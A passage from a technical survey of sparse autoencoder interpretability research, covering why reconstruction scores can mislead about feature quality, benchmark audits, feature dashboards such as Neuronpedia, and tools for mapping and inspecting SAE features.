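The effect on published SAEs depends on how their developers processed the activations. In Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2, the fraction of variance left unexplained is typically only 2% to 5% higher outside the dominant direction than overall. OpenAI's SAEs normalise each token's activation first. For one GPT-2 SAE, measuring the error on the original activations instead raises the ratio of these two fractions from 1.03 to 10.9. In Gemma Scope 2 the median ratio is 2.1. For Qwen Scope, a set of SAEs for Alibaba's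 models, it is about 99, but removing the largest 0.8% of activations lowers it to about 1.03 at the early and middle layers tested. The lower figure is fairer to Qwen Scope, because its developers left out extreme activations in training. Two SAEs' scores for variance explained are comparable only if both treat the tokens with extreme activations in the same way.

### Equal averages, different damage

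Even without a dominant direction, two reconstructions with the same squared error can lose different information. If an activation has two coordinates, one SAE might blur the first and another might blur the second by the same amount. A classifier that relies on the first coordinate would then work well on only one of the reconstructions. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) proves that such pairs exist with equal squared error and equal L0.

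Deshpande used this freedom to train SAEs that preserve more of the information that simple classifiers can use in the activations. The method fits linear predictors to the original activations and to the reconstructions, and penalises the SAE when the two sets of predictions differ. Deshpande trained three such SAEs on GPT-2 small, each paired with an ordinary SAE that had the same random start and training data. In all three pairs, the new SAE's squared error was slightly lower, by at most 0.3%, while the disagreement between predictions was about 11% lower. The new SAEs did clearly better on about two thirds of randomly chosen prediction targets and clearly worse on 9% to 10%.

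The splicing results were also mixed. On 2,048 passages of web text, the average KL divergence from the original model was 1% to 3% lower with the new SAEs than with the ordinary ones. But accuracy with the new SAEs was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower on indirect object identification, a task in which the model reads something like "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to" and should continue with "Anna". The drop appeared in all three pairs and was larger than sampling noise would explain.

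A researcher choosing between these SAEs by average KL would therefore pick the one that does worse on this task. Few tokens in ordinary web text depend on working out which of two people received something, so an average over such text mostly reflects other abilities. Deshpande tested only one layer of one small model, but someone studying a particular behaviour should still measure the damage to that behaviour directly.

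### How the right features can score worse

The second inference, from little damage to good features, is harder to test because nobody knows the true features of a real language model. Researchers therefore test it on artificial activations built from known features. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) used such data to show that an SAE with the true features can have a larger reconstruction error than one with wrong features. This happens when the SAE has fewer active features than the data.

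Suppose, for example, that there are two true features, A and B, at right angles, each with a strength of 1 when present. Of the tokens that contain B, 80% also contain A. The SAE can use only one feature per token.

| Token contains | Squared error with directions A and B | Squared error with direction A and the diagonal between A and B |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 0 | 0 |
| B only | 0 | 0.5 |
| A and B | 1 | 0 |

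When both features are present, the correct SAE must leave one out. The incorrect SAE rebuilds the pair exactly with its diagonal feature and errs only on the rarer tokens where B appears alone. Over all tokens that contain B, the average error is 0.8 for the correct SAE and 0.1 for the incorrect one. Training on squared error would therefore produce the incorrect SAE, whose second feature mixes two separate concepts.

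Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same effect in a larger simulation with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. They compared an SAE trained with an L0 of only 5 to one that had the true feature directions and the same L0. The trained SAE had the lower squared error, 2.73 compared with 4.88, although every one of its features was a mixture. In a simulation with five features, reducing L0 from the correct value of 2 to 1.8 was enough for training to move the SAE away from the correct solution, where it had started, and cause mixing. They also prove that when L0 is too low, the correct solution is not even a local minimum of the squared error.

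Features that rarely occur together also get mixed, but with the opposite sign. If texts about French poetry rarely mention Harry Potter, the French-poetry feature will contain a small negative component of the Harry Potter feature. Most pairs of concepts rarely occur together, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect an SAE whose L0 is too low to have this kind of noise in nearly every feature.

An L0 that is too high also produces mixtures, but many features remain correct. Training recovered the true features when L0 started high and was lowered to the correct value, but did not fully recover them when L0 started too low and was raised.

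This undermines the usual practice of comparing SAE designs by plotting reconstruction error against L0 and preferring the design with the lower curve. Below the true L0, a training method that found exactly the right features would do worse on this comparison. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured squared error, not the increase in loss from splicing, but the SAE with the wrong features would probably do better on that measure too, since it gives later layers something closer to the original activation.

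To check whether real SAEs are below the true L0, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a test based on how similar an SAE's decoder directions are to one another. In the simulations, the average similarity was lowest at the true L0, because directions that mix features share components, which makes them more alike. They then applied a related measure to SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, and classifiers that use only a few features were most accurate at the L0 it indicated. They conclude that most SAEs in common use have too low an L0. This fits the finding for Gemma 3 that raising L0 reduced the damage without making features noticeably harder to interpret. But the main simulations assume that features are straight directions at right angles, which may not be true of a real model, and there may be no single correct L0.

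### Random features that score well

If good scores require good features, an SAE with random features should score badly. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, after running their own simulation. In the simulation, they generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. As in real models, some features were far more common than others. They gave the SAEs the right number of features and the right L0.

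Four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance in this data, but TopK found about five times as many of the true features as the other three. TopK recovered 43% of them, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7% to 9%, and almost all the features those three found were the most common ones. In an easier version of the data, where all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK closely matched only three of the 3,200, despite explaining about 67% of the variance.

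On real activations, where the true features are unknown, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with three partly random ones. One kept its random decoder directions throughout training, one kept its random encoder, and a "soft-frozen" one could adjust its decoder directions but had to keep each within a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random starting point. These are some of their results for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

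| Measure | SAE design | L0 | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | JumpReLU | 160 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy of a classifier that uses one feature | BatchTopK | 225 | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |

The soft-frozen SAEs also scored about as well as trained ones on automated interpretability (0.88 compared with 0.90) and on RAVEL, which tests whether one fact can be edited without changing others. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that passing the standard tests isn't enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

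The soft-frozen result is less damaging than it looks, because these features are far from random and training can still put a lot of information into the SAE. A feature that must keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting direction can turn by up to 37 degrees. If it starts at right angles to a true feature, it can reach a similarity of 0.6 to that feature, which is very unlikely to happen by chance in 2,304 dimensions.

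The fully frozen versions are a cleaner comparison, and they did much worse, leaving 40% to 42% of the variance unexplained, compared with 15% for the trained SAE. Reconstruction quality therefore differed between learned and random directions here, while the one-feature classifier's results did not show the difference. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will correlate with a given concept by chance. These results therefore count against probing as a test of feature quality more than against reconstruction. The simulation is stronger evidence against using variance explained.

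### The same scores from different features

If splicing scores identified a particular set of features, two SAEs with similar scores would have similar features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this by training SAEs on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and comparing each with an SAE trained on 500 million. They counted a feature as shared only if both its encoder direction and its decoder direction had a cosine similarity above 0.7 to those of the same partner. For Gemma-2-2B, the results were:

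| Training tokens | Shared features, BatchTopK | Shared features, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

Even the SAEs trained on 5 million tokens came close to the reference on loss recovered. For example, one ReLU SAE scored 0.993 after 5 million tokens and 0.995 after 500 million. These scores are close partly because the scale of loss recovered is compressed. The remaining damage was 0.7% of the zero-ablation damage after 5 million tokens, about 40% more than the 0.5% after 500 million. Still, the features of the BatchTopK SAEs changed almost completely while the damage differed only modestly.

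Less training data only partly explains the mismatch. Delisle and Tan discuss earlier work by Paulo and Belrose, who found that two SAEs trained on Llama-3-8B, identical except for their random initialization, shared only about 30% of their features. Delisle and Tan used a looser criterion, comparing only decoder directions, and found counterparts for 47% to 66% of the features in their ordinary SAEs.

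The mismatch was worst among the features whose removal raised the loss most. In five of Delisle and Tan's models, 43 to 48 of the top 50 had no counterpart in another run, compared with an expected 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

The dominant direction explains this too, because there are many equally accurate ways to rebuild it. Suppose the dominant component of an activation is (3, 0). One feature with direction (1, 0) and activation 3 rebuilds it exactly. So do two features with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with activation 2.5, because their second coordinates cancel. If a TopK SAE has room for both features, training does not favor the single one, and each random start may produce a different combination. Removing one of the two leaves (1.5, 2) or (1.5, −2), which has a large second coordinate that the original lacked. The loss then rises sharply, even though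 the removed feature's direction is arbitrary.

Delisle and Tan tested this explanation by adding a small L1 penalty to TopK training in GPT-2 small. The penalty favours the single feature, which has an activation of 3, over the pair, whose activations add up to 5. The share of top-50 features that reappeared in another run rose from 6% to 95%, while L0 and the reconstruction error outside the dominant direction changed by less than 1%. The penalty thus helped to select a consistent set of features with hardly any effect on the reconstruction score, even though L1 has a reputation for harming SAEs by shrinking activations.

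Choosing features by this ranking can waste a researcher's effort. In one test, Delisle and Tan picked five features from the top 50 and edited them to make a model switch between "is" and "are" when the subject changed. The edits never worked with the ordinary ranking in GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. After they excluded features that pointed partly along the dominant direction, the edits worked in 9%, 32% and 4% of cases, respectively. In Gemma-2-2B, where that direction is less dominant, the edits worked about 65% of the time with either ranking.

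Low reproducibility doesn't prove that the features are meaningless. Ghosh and colleagues cite Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that unstable features tend to lie in the same small subspaces from run to run. Two SAEs may therefore capture the same information but divide it into different features. That would be enough for a good splicing score, but it wouldn't show that any one feature is a real unit of the model's computation.

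### Which measures can tell autoencoders apart?

Since reconstruction can't settle which features are right, SAEBench includes several tests that are meant to measure feature quality more directly. Chanin audited six of them in May 2026 by asking three questions:

- Does a test give the same SAE the same score when only the random seed changes?
- On artificial data with known features, do SAEs that are closer to the truth score higher?
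- During training, does the test distinguish between SAEs by more than its own fluctuations, and do scores improve as training goes on?

Two tests, spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP), did badly. SCR deletes the features for a misleading attribute. TPP deletes the features that matter most to one classifier, such as one that recognises a particular profession, and checks whether classifiers for other professions are unharmed. Both tests have a setting for the number of features to delete, and its standard value is 10.

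TPP was very noisy at this setting. Across five seeds, the standard deviation was 39% of the average score for one Gemma Scope SAE. On artificial data, TPP's correlation with the SAEs' true quality was about zero. SCR's correlation was 0.65 with 10 deleted features, but a perfect SAE, built from the true features, scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 deleted features, SCR's correlation was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to score lower. At that setting, both scores also fell as training progressed. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP.

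The SCR results that counted against ReSAEs and against finetuning ReLU SAEs therefore say little about the quality of the features.

The reconstruction measures were by far the best at telling SAEs apart. Chanin trained four clearly different SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and divided the spread of each score between them by its fluctuation from one snapshot of training to the next:

| Measure | Spread between SAEs divided by fluctuation |
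|---|---|
| Squared error, variance explained | 14.2 |
| KL divergence | 10.4 |
| Cross-entropy | 8.4 |
| Classifiers using a few features, 113 datasets | 5.4–6.6 |
| Automated interpretability | 1.8 |

A high ratio shows that a measure is precise, but a repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing, as Chanin points out about the SAEBench tests in general. The number of features in an SAE, for example, wouldn't fluctuate at all, but it doesn't show whether they are the right features. The comparison also made it easy for reconstruction measures to do well, because two of the four SAEs had 50 active features per token and the other two had 100. More active features nearly always reduce the reconstruction error, so these measures would separate the two pairs even if the features were equally good.

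Chanin nevertheless rates the validity of the reconstruction measures as high and recommends reporting them by default. This is sensible for checking that an SAE has trained properly, but the audit's correlations with the truth are for sparse probing, SCR and TPP, not for reconstruction. Whether better reconstruction means a better SAE would also depend on how a good SAE is defined. In the artificial data, as L0 increased, the match between decoder directions and true features stayed level or rose slightly, but in four of the five designs the features became less accurate in when they were active. Reconstruction normally improves with L0, so choosing SAEs by reconstruction in those four designs would tend to favour ones whose features are active at the wrong times.

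Automated interpretability and classifier tests, by contrast, can't detect a faulty decoder, because both use only the times at which features are active. Chanin took a Gemma Scope SAE and shuffled its decoder, so that each feature was active on the same tokens as before but wrote a different feature's direction. The automated interpretability score stayed at 0.79 and classifier accuracy at about 0.86, while the score on RAVEL, which edits the model through the decoder, fell from 0.70 to 0.29. Splicing would also reveal a shuffled decoder, since the reconstructions would be wrong at nearly every token. A researcher who relies on automated descriptions of features therefore still needs a splicing test, even though a good result on it can't confirm that the descriptions are right.

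## How are features shown to researchers?

A feature dashboard shows when a single feature is active and how it affects the model's predictions, whereas a splicing score applies to a whole SAE. Most dashboards are based on the interface that Bricken and colleagues published in October 2023 for their one-layer model.

### Example texts

To produce the examples, the software runs the language model over a large sample of text, passes every activation through the SAE's encoder, and records how active the feature is at each token. It then picks short passages where the feature was active and shades each token in proportion to the feature's activation there. Readers can see which word activated the feature and look for the reason in the surrounding words.

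Showing only the passages with the highest activations can make a feature look more specific than it is. Bricken and colleagues therefore divided the range between zero and the feature's highest activation into 11 equal intervals and sampled passages from each. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) trained an SAE on a model that sorts news articles by topic. One feature's strongest examples were nearly all about nuclear weapons, but at moderate activations it responded to "troops", "threat" and "operation" in stories about international conflict in general. Another feature's strongest examples were about the Space Shuttle, but its weaker ones included the verb "shuttled" in a story unrelated to space.

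Kerrigan and colleagues showed only a few tokens around the peak activation, and people who tried their tool often asked for the whole article. A token's activation depends on all the text up to that token, so a reader who copies a short snippet into a test box may get a different activation from the one displayed.

### The histogram and the firing rate

A histogram shows how often the feature takes each activation value. For their most closely studied features, Bricken and colleagues also coloured the bars by whether the text fitted their interpretation. One of these features responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens where the feature is active. That share is 25% where the feature is barely active and 98% where its activation is above 5.

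Weak activations are usually much more common than strong ones, so a plain histogram can make them look too important. A variant of the histogram weights each token by its activation. If a feature has an activation of 1 on 90 tokens and an activation of 9 on 10 other tokens, the weak activations are 90% of the count but only half of the total activation, which is closer to their share of the feature's influence on the model.

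The firing rate, or activation density, is the share of tokens on which the feature is active. Of the 4,096 features in the SAE that Bricken and colleagues examined most, 168 were never active in 100 million examples, and another 292 were active less than once in a million.

The size of the text sample limits how many examples of a rare feature a dashboard can show. Many dashboards on Neuronpedia, a public website for inspecting the internals of language models, use 24,576 passages of 128 tokens, or about 3.1 million tokens. A Neuronpedia page for an SAE from Gemma Scope 2 uses 238,145 passages of 512 tokens from conversations with chatbots, or about 122 million tokens. It lists one feature's density, the share of tokens on which the feature is active, as 0.000%. Because that figure is rounded, the feature could still be active on up to about 600 tokens in the larger sample. At the same density,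 it would be active on at most about 15 tokens in the smaller one, which is too few to fill the lower activation ranges.

Firing rates from different tools are not always comparable. Kerrigan and colleagues count the share of articles in which the feature is active on at least one token. By this measure, a feature that is active on 0.1% of tokens would have a firing rate of about 10% in 100-token articles, if its activations were independent across tokens.

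### The output tokens a feature raises and lowers

The dashboard's lists of "positive logits" and "negative logits" contain the tokens that the feature makes most and least likely to come next. Logits are the scores that the model converts into probabilities at the end. For an SAE on the residual stream, the software multiplies the feature's decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, the final matrix that turns the residual stream into logits:

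$$\mathbf{w}_i = W_U\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

The result has one number for each token in the vocabulary, called the logit weight. The calculation uses only the weights of the SAE and the model, so it requires no text.

Feature 1 from the worked example at the start has the direction (0.8, 0.6) and an activation of 4. Suppose that the model's vocabulary has five tokens:

| Token | Row of $W_U$ | Logit weight | After subtracting the median | Times the activation of 4 |
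|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (0.4, 0.3) | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.6 |
| dog | (0.3, 0.1) | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.8 |
| the | (−0.1, 0.3) | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| tax | (0, −0.5) | −0.30 | −0.40 | −1.6 |
| seven | (−0.5, 0) | −0.40 | −0.50 | −2.0 |

The dashboard would list "cat" and "dog" as positive logits and "seven" and "tax" as negative ones. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only differences between tokens matter. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and Bricken and colleagues set each feature's median weight to zero. With an activation of 4, the feature multiplies the odds of "cat" against "the" by $e^{1.6}$, or about 5.

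Bricken and colleagues trained their SAE on MLP neurons instead of the residual stream, so they first had to multiply the feature's direction by the MLP's output weights. They also approximated the final normalisation, which rescales the residual stream just before the unembedding. The resulting logit weights cover nearly everything that happens between the feature and the output in a one-layer model, but in a deeper model they describe only the direct path and omit the feature's effects through later layers.

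A histogram of all the logit weights can be more informative than a list of the ten highest and ten lowest tokens. The histogram for the Arabic feature had a large peak at zero and a much smaller one far to the right. The smaller peak consisted of Arabic characters and the fragments that the tokenizer splits them into. The spread around zero probably comes from interference between features in superposition. A separate group on the right is a much better sign of a real effect than a list of top tokens, because such a list can be made for any feature.

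### Correlated neurons and similar features

Two more tables compare the feature with the model's individual neurons, so researchers can check whether the SAE has merely rediscovered one of them. "Neuron alignment" lists the largest coordinates of the decoder direction. "Correlated neurons" lists the neurons whose activations rise and fall most closely with the feature's over many tokens.

The Neuronpedia page for a GPT-2 small feature labelled "references to websites and their functionalities" shows typical values. The direction's largest coordinate is 0.12, which is 0.6% of the sum of all the coordinates' absolute values. A random direction would give almost the same figures, since with 768 coordinates and a total length of 1, a typical coordinate is about 0.04 and the largest is usually about 0.12. This SAE works on the output of an attention block, so the "neurons" on the page are coordinates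 of that output. The feature's highest correlation with any of them is also only 0.12, so it clearly doesn't correspond to a single one.

Bricken and colleagues found correlation more reliable than decoder alignment for checking whether a feature resembles a single neuron. In earlier experiments, they had occasionally used correlation to find a similar neuron that they missed using the decoder direction, perhaps because neurons differ in scale. The neuron that correlated best with the Arabic feature responded to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic accounted for only a small part of its activity. Someone studying the model one neuron at a time would probably have missed that the model handles Arabic separately.

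Dashboards can also list similar features, measured by the correlation of their activations or the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. Correlation finds features that are active on the same tokens, while cosine similarity finds features that write similar vectors into the model. Correlation can also compare features from different models, whose directions are not comparable. Bricken and colleagues trained a second one-layer model from a different random start and found a feature in it whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the Arabic feature.

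### What happens when the feature is removed

Logit weights are a prediction from the model's weights about what a feature does. To measure the effect on real text, Bricken and colleagues ran the model up to the MLP, set one feature to zero throughout the passage, and let the model finish. In the notation of the earlier sections, they replaced each activation $\mathbf{x}$ with

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

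The effect on the token $w_t$ is then its rise in loss:

$$\Delta L_t = \ln p(w_t) - \ln p'(w_t)$$

Here $p$ is the probability from the unmodified model and $p'$ is the probability after the feature is removed. The interface underlines a token in blue if the feature helped to predict it and in red if the feature made the prediction worse. In one short Arabic passage, removing the feature made the model worse at predicting every token in Arabic script and better at predicting the full stop, which Arabic shares with other scripts.

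This is the loss increase from the splicing test, calculated for one feature and one token at a time. It keeps the error term, which splicing drops, so it works even when the SAE's reconstructions are poor.

Bricken and colleagues ran the reverse experiment by turning features up. In one test, they gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10, held the Arabic feature at its highest observed value, and sampled a continuation. The generated text matched their interpretations of the features they tested this way.

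### From Anthropic's interface to Neuronpedia

The 2023 interface covered only Anthropic's small models. *SAE Visualizer* (McDougall, 2024) introduced sae_vis, a library that reproduces the interface for other people's SAEs. One user commented on the *sae vis announcement post* that the library had saved DeepMind's interpretability team from writing their own. Later versions added tables of correlations between features and support for SAEs on attention outputs. They also let the user hover over a token to see how removing the feature changes the probability of the correct token. McDougall no longer actively maintains the library and recommends SAELens, a larger set of tools that uses a fork of it.

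*SAEDashboard* (Decode Research, 2024) adapts McDougall's code to produce dashboards in bulk. It processes features and tokens in batches, accepts any SAE in the SAELens library, and can export its results to Neuronpedia. It can also display cross-layer transcoders, one layer at a time.

OpenAI built its own viewer for the SAEs of Gao and colleagues. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* describes the basic method as showing documents in which the feature activates. In a blog post of the same name, Willison tried the viewer's random-feature button and found a feature that seemed to combine God's approval, telling a doctor about one's prescriptions, and information passed to the Admiralty. The viewer offered only 65,536 features, although the largest SAE had 16 million. It also showed activations on the Pile instead of OpenAI's internal training data.

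Neuronpedia became the main public site for dashboards. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, started it as a place where volunteers could explain individual neurons, and later refocused it on SAEs. Lin (2025) announced the release of its code and four terabytes of data in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*. According to Neuronpedia's guide *SAE Features*, each feature has its own web address and comment section, and users can collect features in lists, write explanations, and vote on existing ones. The most useful addition is probably the live test, in which a user types any text and sees where the feature is active. Readers can use it to try to refute an explanation, which they can't do with a fixed page of examples.

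Language models write most of the explanations. One of Neuronpedia's labelling methods gives the labelling model 24 tokens around each activation peak, the peak token itself, and the ten output tokens that the feature promotes most strongly. Other methods use only the activations. Another language model gives some explanations a score of up to 100.

As of late 2026, Neuronpedia lets users search more than 50 million features and other directions, either by the meaning of their explanations or by running text through a model. The models include Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Users can steer many of the models, including chat models, and programmers can do all of this through an API. Alongside SAEs, the site now gives equal prominence to natural language autoencoders, which translate a model's activations directly into text, and to a tool for monitoring the character a chat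 model adopts. In October 2026, Neuronpedia's blog, *The Residual Stream*, announced Drift Calibrator, an interface research project with the MIT Media Lab.

### Reading one feature

Feature 4279 in one of Bloom's SAEs for GPT-2 small is a good one to practise on. Its Neuronpedia page first gives its place in the model. The SAE has 24,576 features and was trained on the residual stream just before layer 4 (counting from zero), so eight layers follow. The feature's density is 0.005%, which means it was active on about 160 of the 3.1 million tokens sampled from OpenWebText, so it probably responds to something specific.

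The page shows two conflicting automatic explanations of the feature. The one from GPT-3.5 Turbo is "words related to optics or vision-related terms", while the one from the newer GPT-4o mini is references to "Opt" or its variations in a scientific or technical context.

The tokens it raises most help to decide between them:

| Raised token | Logit weight | Word it forms after "opt" |
|---|---|---|
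| imum | 1.02 | optimum |
| opt | 0.99 | – |
| imal | 0.92 | optimal |
| ometry | 0.90 | optometry |
| oshenko | 0.90 | – |
| ima | 0.86 | optima |
| omet | 0.85 | start of "optometrist" |
| aye | 0.85 | – |
| ometric | 0.82 | optometric |
| icians | 0.82 | opticians |

Seven of the ten tokens complete a word that begins with "opt". Some of these words concern vision, which would explain the first label, but "optimum" and "optimal" don't. So the feature seems to be active on the fragment "opt" and to help the model finish the word. "Technical context" may be unnecessary, since most words that begin with "opt" are somewhat technical. Two other tokens, "oshenko" and "aye", don't fit and may be interference.

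The lowered tokens, such as "UGH", "ppo" and "SHIP", have no obvious theme. Four of the ten look like gibberish because the page prints the raw bytes of Japanese characters. Lists of lowered tokens are often uninformative, but their weights give a rough way to judge the size of the positive weights. The largest negative weight here is −0.79, so the top positive weight of 1.02 doesn't stand out much.

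For comparison, a feature in Gemma 2 9B is labeled "dashboard" on its Neuronpedia page. It raises "Dashboard" by 2.17, while its largest negative weight is −0.36. All ten of its raised tokens are forms of "dashboard" or "dash". The sizes of the weights are not directly comparable between models, but the contrast between positive and negative weights on each page is, and it makes the dashboard feature's effect much clearer than the first feature's. The dashboard feature is also rare for its SAE. Its density is 0.003%, while the average is about 30 times higher, at 0.092% (an L0 of 121 divided by 131,072 features).

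A careful reader would next read the example texts for feature 4279, especially those that activate it weakly, and then run the live test on "optimum", "optician", "opt out" and "lens". If the feature concerns vision, it should activate on "lens" but not on "opt out". If it helps to finish words, it should not activate on "lens", and the result for "opt out" would show whether it distinguishes the verb "opt" from the beginning of a longer word. The model reads from left to right, so the space after "opt" can't affect the activation at "opt", and any such distinction would have to come from the earlier words. The test should therefore include a few words of context before each example.

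### All the features active on one text

Researchers can find texts for a given feature in the feature view, or use the prompt view to list the features active on a given text. Bricken and colleagues provided a prompt view for 25 fixed texts, and the sae_vis library extended it to any text the user supplies. The user picks a token and a way to rank the features, and the library lists the highest-scoring ones.

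Researchers need to rank the active features because there are so many. With an L0 of 100, a 50-token text produces 5,000 feature activations. The simplest method ranks features by the size of their activation, and another ranks them by their effect on the next-token prediction. The two methods can give opposite results. Suppose one feature has an activation of 10 and a logit weight of 0.01 for the correct next token, and another has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5. The first has the larger activation but adds only 0.1 to the token's logit, while the second adds 1. Ranking by activation describes how the model represents the text, but ranking by effect is better for finding out why the model made a particular prediction.

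The prompt view is also better for finding gaps in an explanation. The Arabic feature of Bricken and colleagues is inactive on the common prefix "al-" ("the"). A view of all the features active on an Arabic passage shows that another Arabic feature is active in exactly those places, while the first feature's own dashboard shows only an apparent failure. Similarly, when the tokenizer splits an Arabic character into two tokens, one feature responds to the first token and another to the second. The feature view is still the right place to check a label, because a single text can't show what else the feature responds to.

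Kerrigan and colleagues found demand for a prompt view in a small user study of their tool, SAEfarer, which shows one feature at a time and helps the user choose which ones to open. It can rank features by how often a news classifier makes a particular mistake on the articles that activate them, such as calling a science story a business story. Five PhD students who work on interpretability or explainability each spent half an hour using it to explore the classifier. They found these rankings helpful, but most also wanted to see every feature active on a given text, and three wanted to search for features by the tokens they respond to. One participant called SAEfarer a nice tool but said "it will be limited by the quality of the SAEs". The students gave it an average of 79 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, which counts as good. The questionnaire didn't test whether their conclusions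 about the classifier were right, and five specialists are a narrow sample.

*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a prompt view for people who want to know whether an AI wrote a particular text. The prompt view suits this task because someone accused of submitting an AI-written essay needs an explanation of that one essay. The detector takes SAE features from four points in a language model and feeds them to a classifier. Next to the text, the interface shows a card for each feature with its automatic description, the description's score, and the feature's net contribution to the verdict. The card also shows how many human-written and how many AI-written training texts the feature appeared in. Hovering over a card hides the highlights of all other features, so the user can see which words contributed to the verdict through that feature.

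### Maps of a whole dictionary

For an overview of what an SAE has learned, which neither view gives, researchers usually draw a map with one dot per feature. They most often use UMAP, a method for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions. UMAP finds each feature's nearest neighbours in the original space and arranges the dots so that neighbours stay close together. Bricken and colleagues put 4,096 features from one SAE and 512 from a smaller one on the same map, so readers can see where the larger SAE has several features in place of one in the smaller SAE. Hussein and colleagues mapped the 16,384 features of a Gemma Scope SAE, coloured them by cluster, and had a language model name the clusters. A large share of the features concerned programming, which probably reflects the training data.

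Any such map has to distort distances. Four directions at right angles to one another are all equally far apart, but four points on a flat page can't be. In a square, the diagonals are 41% longer than the sides. An SAE has thousands of features in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so the compression is far more severe. In *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) warn that similar features can end up apart and dissimilar ones together. In one of their examples, two features for music albums were nearest neighbours in the original space, but the UMAP view distorted how close they were.

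The other problem is crowding. If 16,384 dots are spread evenly over a map of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, each dot has about 60 pixels. With a dot for each of the 16 million features of the largest GPT-4 SAE, there would be 16 dots per pixel.

Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, deal with crowding by building several maps at different levels of detail. Their Concept Explorer links each feature to its neighbours and simulates random walks along the links. The features the walks visit most often become landmarks on the next, coarser map, and each landmark stands for the features around it. A user starts with a few landmarks and expands the interesting ones. Among 36,864 features from SmolLM2, a small model, one landmark expanded into 20 features for programming tokens, list separators and similar symbols. Marcílio-Jr and Eler give examples like this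 one but don't test the tool on users.

Marcílio-Jr and Eler's map arranges features by the text of their automatic explanations, not by their decoder directions, so two features with similar labels appear close together even if they have unrelated effects on the model. Quirks of the labelling can also affect the map. The prompt to the labelling model marked each active token with double angle brackets, and several explanations mention such brackets as if they were part of the original text. One of the groups that Marcílio-Jr and Eler point out on the map consists of placeholder markers like these brackets, so it may partly be a product of the prompt.

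### Starting from chosen concepts

Yan and colleagues doubt that showing every feature at once makes sense, partly because many are of low quality. Their SAE Semantic Explorer starts from a list of concepts, such as 1,448 everyday things in 53 categories. For each concept, it retrieves the features whose explanations are similar in meaning (by default, those with a cosine similarity above 0.5). They applied it to SAEs for all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, with about 65,000 features per layer.

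Beside a UMAP view, the tool draws a graph with a method called ball mapper:

1. Choose a radius, and pick features as centres until every feature lies within that radius of at least one centre.
2. Draw one node for each centre, containing all the features within the radius.
3. Connect two nodes if they have a feature in common.

If five features lie at positions 0, 1, 2, 3 and 7 on a line and the radius is 1, centres at 1, 3 and 7 give the nodes {0, 1, 2}, {2, 3} and {7}. The first two nodes are linked because they share the feature at 2, and the third has no links. The links depend only on distances in the original space, so they remain correct however the graph is arranged on the screen. To keep the nodes readable, the tool shrinks the radius until no node holds more than five features.

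In the late layers, one node of the graph, at the border between food and animals, contained features for sugar, honey and bees. Features for food and for electronic devices were mixed in early layers and more clearly separated in deeper ones. The UMAP view of the middle layers showed two large clusters, while the graph showed many smaller ones, so the appearance of two broad groups may be partly due to the UMAP projection.

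The retrieval step is the weak point, because a feature with a bad explanation will be missing or in the wrong place. Searching for "fox" consistently brought up features for Fox News. Yan and colleagues acknowledge this dependence on automatic explanations as a key limitation. Choosing the concepts in advance also prevents users from finding features nobody thought to look for, and finding those is the main reason to have a map.

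*ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) also starts from a concept but adds a check at the end. The user types a query and refines it if it is ambiguous, such as "interest", which could refer to money or hobbies. The system then suggests the layer whose SAE best matches the concept and highlights the matching features on a map. The user tests a chosen feature on new text and steers the model with it to see whether the output changes as expected. This helps catch features retrieved by mistake. If a search for foxes returns a Fox News feature, for example, steering with it should not make the model write about the animal. Li and colleagues report a user study and conclude that the system makes it easier to find and validate features.

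### Graphs across layers

Feature graphs, such as the attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues, use lines to show how features at different layers affect one another on a single prompt. Lines in a ball mapper graph instead join features that resemble each other, whether or not one influences the other.

Even a short prompt activates too many features to draw, so the software first prunes the graph to the nodes and lines with the most influence on the output. Neuronpedia does this with circuit-tracer, an open-source library from Anthropic, and has extended the service to Gemma 3. A user types a prompt, receives a pruned graph, and reads the nodes' dashboards to work out what each node represents. A graph of 50 nodes can therefore require reading 50 dashboards, and one wrong label in the middle of a chain can change how the user interprets the whole graph.

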